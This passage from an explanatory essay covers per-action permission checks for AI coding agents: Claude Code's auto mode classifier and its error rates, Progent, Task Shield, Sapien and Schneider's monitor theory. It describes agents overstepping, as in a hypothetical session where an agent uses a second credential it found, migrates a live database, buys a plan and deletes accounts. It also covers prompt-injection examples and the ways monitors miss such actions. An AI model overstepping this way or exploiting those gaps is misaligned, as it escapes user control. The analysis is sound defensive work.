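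The purchase at step 8 isn't in the research lease, so it needs approval from someone who may spend the shop's money. This works only if the harness can recognize a purchase made in the browser. Under the narrowing rule, the handoff at step 9 fails because neither lease covers accounts, so step 10 never happens.

The developer would have to answer at most three questions, about the failed login, the paid plan and the test accounts. But all of this depends on how the repair lease was written. If the developer had written "sort out the checkout", the person or system that turned that into a lease might have included the live database, and the change at step 6 would then have passed every check.

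## Limits attached to the single action

Even a narrow repair lease permits many commands, including some that could do damage. An operator can therefore have the harness check every action just before it runs. The simplest checks use only the command, while the most elaborate also use the user's messages and the agent's actions so far.

### Fixed rules and rules about arguments

Claude Code first compares each action with rules the user or operator has written. An allow rule lets the action through, a deny rule blocks it, and an ask rule brings up a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts. A fixed rule applies the same way whatever the model has come to believe. But people have to write the rules in advance, and they tend to write broad ones. By June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active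 command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and Anthropic found that many of these rules permitted almost anything.

More precise rules set conditions on a call's arguments. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose rules allow or forbid a tool depending on the values the agent gives it. The system checks forbid rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule.

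In the main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. A language model uses the request to write an initial policy that allows only a search for that email. The email turns out to contain instructions to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for this. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model limits posting to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, but the attempt fails because no rule allows sending email.

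If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the system accepts a new policy P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any change that widens the policy needs approval. This is the narrowing rule applied to one agent over time instead of to a parent and its subagent. A solver (a program that evaluates logical formulas) checks whether a change widens the policy, so a fooled model can't widen it without approval.

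On the AgentDojo benchmark, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the first policy alone reduced it to 2.5%. Only 6% of updates needed approval. Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approved every expansion of the policy, so the results mostly measure how well the model wrote the policies rather than how well the approval step works. Progent also can't prevent harm from calls the task needs, such as a shopping agent ordering the wrong product.

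### Whether the action serves the request

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, replace the question of whether an action is harmful with "Does this serve the intended tasks?" A language model lists the user's requests and scores how much a proposed call e contributes to each request t, from 0 to 1. Intermediate steps count as contributions. The system blocks the call if

Σ ContributesTo(e, t) = 0

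where the sum covers all the user's requests. With GPT-4o, this reduced the success rate of the strongest attack tested from 47.69% to 2.07%. The agent also completed more tasks under that attack, at 69.79% compared with 50.08%.

The test is suited to catching planted instructions, which usually have nothing to do with the request. It is much weaker against an agent that oversteps to help. Using the second credential at step 5 of the checkout session would probably pass, because it helps fix the failing test. The score also covers every request in a session, so each new request increases the range of actions that can pass.

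### Claude Code's auto mode

The classifier in auto mode checks whether the user authorized an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action is related to the user's goal. Some actions don't reach the classifier, either because fixed rules settle them or because they are routine, such as reading project files. The classifier checks the rest in two stages. The first stage gives a single yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it blocks an action, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage is seldom needed.

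The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision, or tool results, which might contain planted instructions. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier was worse at catching overeager actions.

In Anthropic's example of scope escalation, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those whose names matched a pattern. Auto mode would block the command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Task Shield would probably allow it, since deleting old branches contributes to cleaning them up.

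After a block, the agent is supposed to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. When nobody was available to ask, Claude Code originally ended the run. It now refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published its first error rates in March 2026:

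| Actions tested | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls from employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% matters most for drift because it comes from real sessions in which Claude had gone too far. With only 52 cases, however, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, so it seems to be better at assessing harm than authorization.

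Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per tool call, a session with 26 calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm if errors are independent (1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 0.10). In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that roughly 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a block and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone could produce that figure.

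When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it reported that the classifier had blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to its paid testers. Most of the testers had approved those commands. The classifier's block rate stayed level as sessions grew longer. But the commands were clearly dangerous, so the result is weaker evidence of how the classifier handles requests whose scope is unclear.

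Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the manually approved ones. But users chose their own mode and may review by hand when the work is risky, so the difference may partly reflect how risky the work was. One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that he verifies each call himself when working on production infrastructure, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes.

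After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in tests with artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection. Willison wanted more independent confirmation of that result.

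An outside test was much less favorable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests in April 2026. Auto mode missed 81.0% of all unsafe actions and 70.3% of the unsafe actions its classifier judged. The classifier also blocked 31.9% of the safe actions it judged. Ji and colleagues caution that these rates are not comparable with the 17%, because they designed the requests to be hard. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model.

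### Harm comes from actions

A simple argument favors attaching limits to actions. An agent affects the outside world only through tool calls, as Shi and colleagues point out, so an agent that only considers deleting a database has harmed nobody. If the harness refuses every harmful call, the agent can't do harm, even if its reasoning is confused or its lease is badly written. Limits on sessions and tasks would then be rough substitutes for limits on actions.

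A check on a single action doesn't have to detect where one task ends and the next begins. It also happens when the most information is available, because by then the agent has named the database or reached the final price. At PocketOS, a check on one request could have saved the database regardless of why the agent sent it.

The harness still needs information about what an action will do, which may not be clear from the command's text. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs each command in a sandbox first and gives the approver a short report of its effects. In one case, a migration the user had requested would also have dropped three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without a report, and the sandbox added about half a second to each allowed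 command. A check like this might have prevented the Prisma deletion in July 2026.

Harmless actions can also combine into a harmful result. If a rule allows any purchase of up to $50, an agent can spend $400 in ten purchases of $40 without breaking it. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) observes that a single call may look harmless while the whole run is unsafe. Refusing every call that is harmful by itself would not prevent such a run.

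The same command can also be right in one task and wrong in another. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of a tool that sends money. An agent needs the tool when a user asks it to refund whoever paid them last week, but sending money while summarizing an inbox would be theft. A fixed rule cannot block the theft without also blocking the refund.

A defender of action limits can reply that the check should consider an action's context. *ToolSafe* (2026) defines such a check as

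y = f(a, H, u, T)

where a is the proposed action, H is the history of earlier actions and their results, u is the user's request, T describes the tools, and y is the verdict. This answers both objections, because H can include the earlier purchases and u can show whether the user asked for a refund. But the limit now depends on the session and the task as well as the action. The argument is a good reason to enforce limits at the action, though it doesn't follow that the action alone should determine them.

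### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping it before a violation. Because the monitor has information only about the steps so far, it can't enforce a rule unless every violation occurs at a definite step and cannot be undone later. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties.

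Schneider describes the monitor as a security automaton. It has a set of states Q, one or more starting states, a set of possible inputs I (here, the agent's actions) and a transition function

δ : Q × I → 2^Q

For each state and action, δ gives the set of states the automaton may enter next. If that set is empty, the monitor stops the program. In Schneider's first example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file:

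| Current state | Program reads a file | Program sends a message | Program does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read | Move to "file read" | Allow, stay | Allow, stay |
| File read | Allow, stay | Stop | Allow, stay |

Suppose the program sends a message, reads a file and tries to send the same message again. The monitor allows the first message and blocks the second, although the two actions are identical. It can do this only because it keeps a record that the program has read a file.

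Different rules require different amounts of memory:

| Rule | What the monitor must remember |
|---|---|
| Never delete a storage volume | Nothing |
| Send nothing after reading a file | Whether the program has read one |
| Spend no more than $100 in total | The total so far |
| Delete only jobs that the agent created in this session | A list of those jobs |
| Refund only someone who paid last week | The payments the agent has looked up |

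Only the first is purely a limit on single actions. The fourth resembles one of auto mode's default rules, which lets Claude delete only the jobs it created earlier in the session. Basin et al. (2012) note that monitors can enforce access rules based on history, so a monitor can enforce a Chinese Wall too.

Tiffany and colleagues built the last rule into Sapien. Before the agent starts, a language model writes a policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions. For the refund, the agent must first list the transactions. It may then send money only to someone who made a payment last week, and only in an amount that appears among those payments. Assuming an attacker had full control of the agent, the policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks. On Toolathlon, that was about twice as many as simple lists of permitted tools ruled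 out. Agents completed nearly as many tasks with the policies as without limits.

A monitor of this kind can't enforce every goal. It can stop a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except delivering, but it can't make the seller deliver. Similarly, it can keep an agent from leaving a repair for other work, but the agent may stop working altogether. It also can't enforce information flow rules exactly, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have done if the secret had been different. It can only enforce a stricter rule, which will also block some harmless actions. This helps explain why the label systems used for session limits prevented so many tasks from being completed.

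Schneider's monitor halts the program at the first violation. *More Enforceable Security Policies*, by Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, studies monitors that can also suppress an action or insert others. When auto mode intervenes, it usually suppresses a single action and lets the agent continue.

A check can also fail if it depends on an instruction that the session later loses. If a user writes "don't push", auto mode blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But the classifier finds that instruction by rereading the conversation at each check, so the block can be lost if context compaction removes the message. Anthropic advises writing a deny rule when the limit has to hold.

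### Approval fatigue

Asking a person to approve every action would supply plenty of context, but people stop paying attention. The paid testers refused less often as a session went on, which is better evidence of this than the high approval rate in Claude Code. Most Claude Code prompts concern harmless commands, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Some users stop reviewing altogether, and Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that skips permission prompts.

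*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't make clear how it would affect files. Some reports involved both problems. The collection contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often review prevents damage.

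Asking a person to approve more actions can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. In its model, the second guard has the worse outcome because routine requests tire the person, who then has less attention for a dangerous one. The model assumes this fatigue and shows its effects, but doesn't measure how common it is.

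*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends allowing low-risk actions, asking before risky ones, and always blocking some. It also suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope before starting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. Software can therefore check every action while people watch the work and answer only the questions that need their judgment.

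### The checkout session with and without context

Suppose the harness has only a fixed list of commands. It permits reading and editing files, logging in to databases, running migrations, browsing and starting subagents, and it forbids deleting accounts.

The harness allows steps 1 to 4. It also allows step 5, because the agent may log in to a database with any password, and step 6, because it runs the same migration command as step 4. If the operator forbids migrations instead, the harness blocks steps 4 and 6, and the agent can't finish the repair this way. A rule on arguments, as in Progent, could allow migrations only at the staging address.

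The comparison at step 7, the purchase at step 8 and the handoff at step 9 all pass this check, which treats the purchase like any other browser click. The harness blocks the deletions at step 10, but it would also block them if the developer had asked for them.

Suppose a classifier like the one in auto mode checks the session. Steps 1 to 3 are ordinary debugging, and the developer supplied the credential for step 4. Step 5 closely matches one of Anthropic's examples of what auto mode should block, in which an agent gets a login error and searches configuration files for other credentials. The agent would have to find another approach or ask the developer for a new password.

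If the classifier misses step 5, it could still block step 6, because auto mode blocks migrations of live databases by default. But it would have to recognize that the database is live, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may have too little information about the user's environment to detect a risk.

If the classifier misses each step 17% of the time and the errors are independent, the change reaches the live database in about 3% of such sessions (0.17²). At the 70.3% miss rate that Ji and colleagues measured on ambiguous requests, the figure is about 49%. The errors are probably not independent, because a classifier that treats the credential as covered by the request may well treat the migration the same way. The risk would then be higher than either figure.

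The classifier should also block step 8, since the developer asked only for a comparison. If its handoff check misses step 9, it can still stop step 10. Auto mode's default rules block deleting lasting data that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name, and "tidy up test accounts" doesn't name any specific account.
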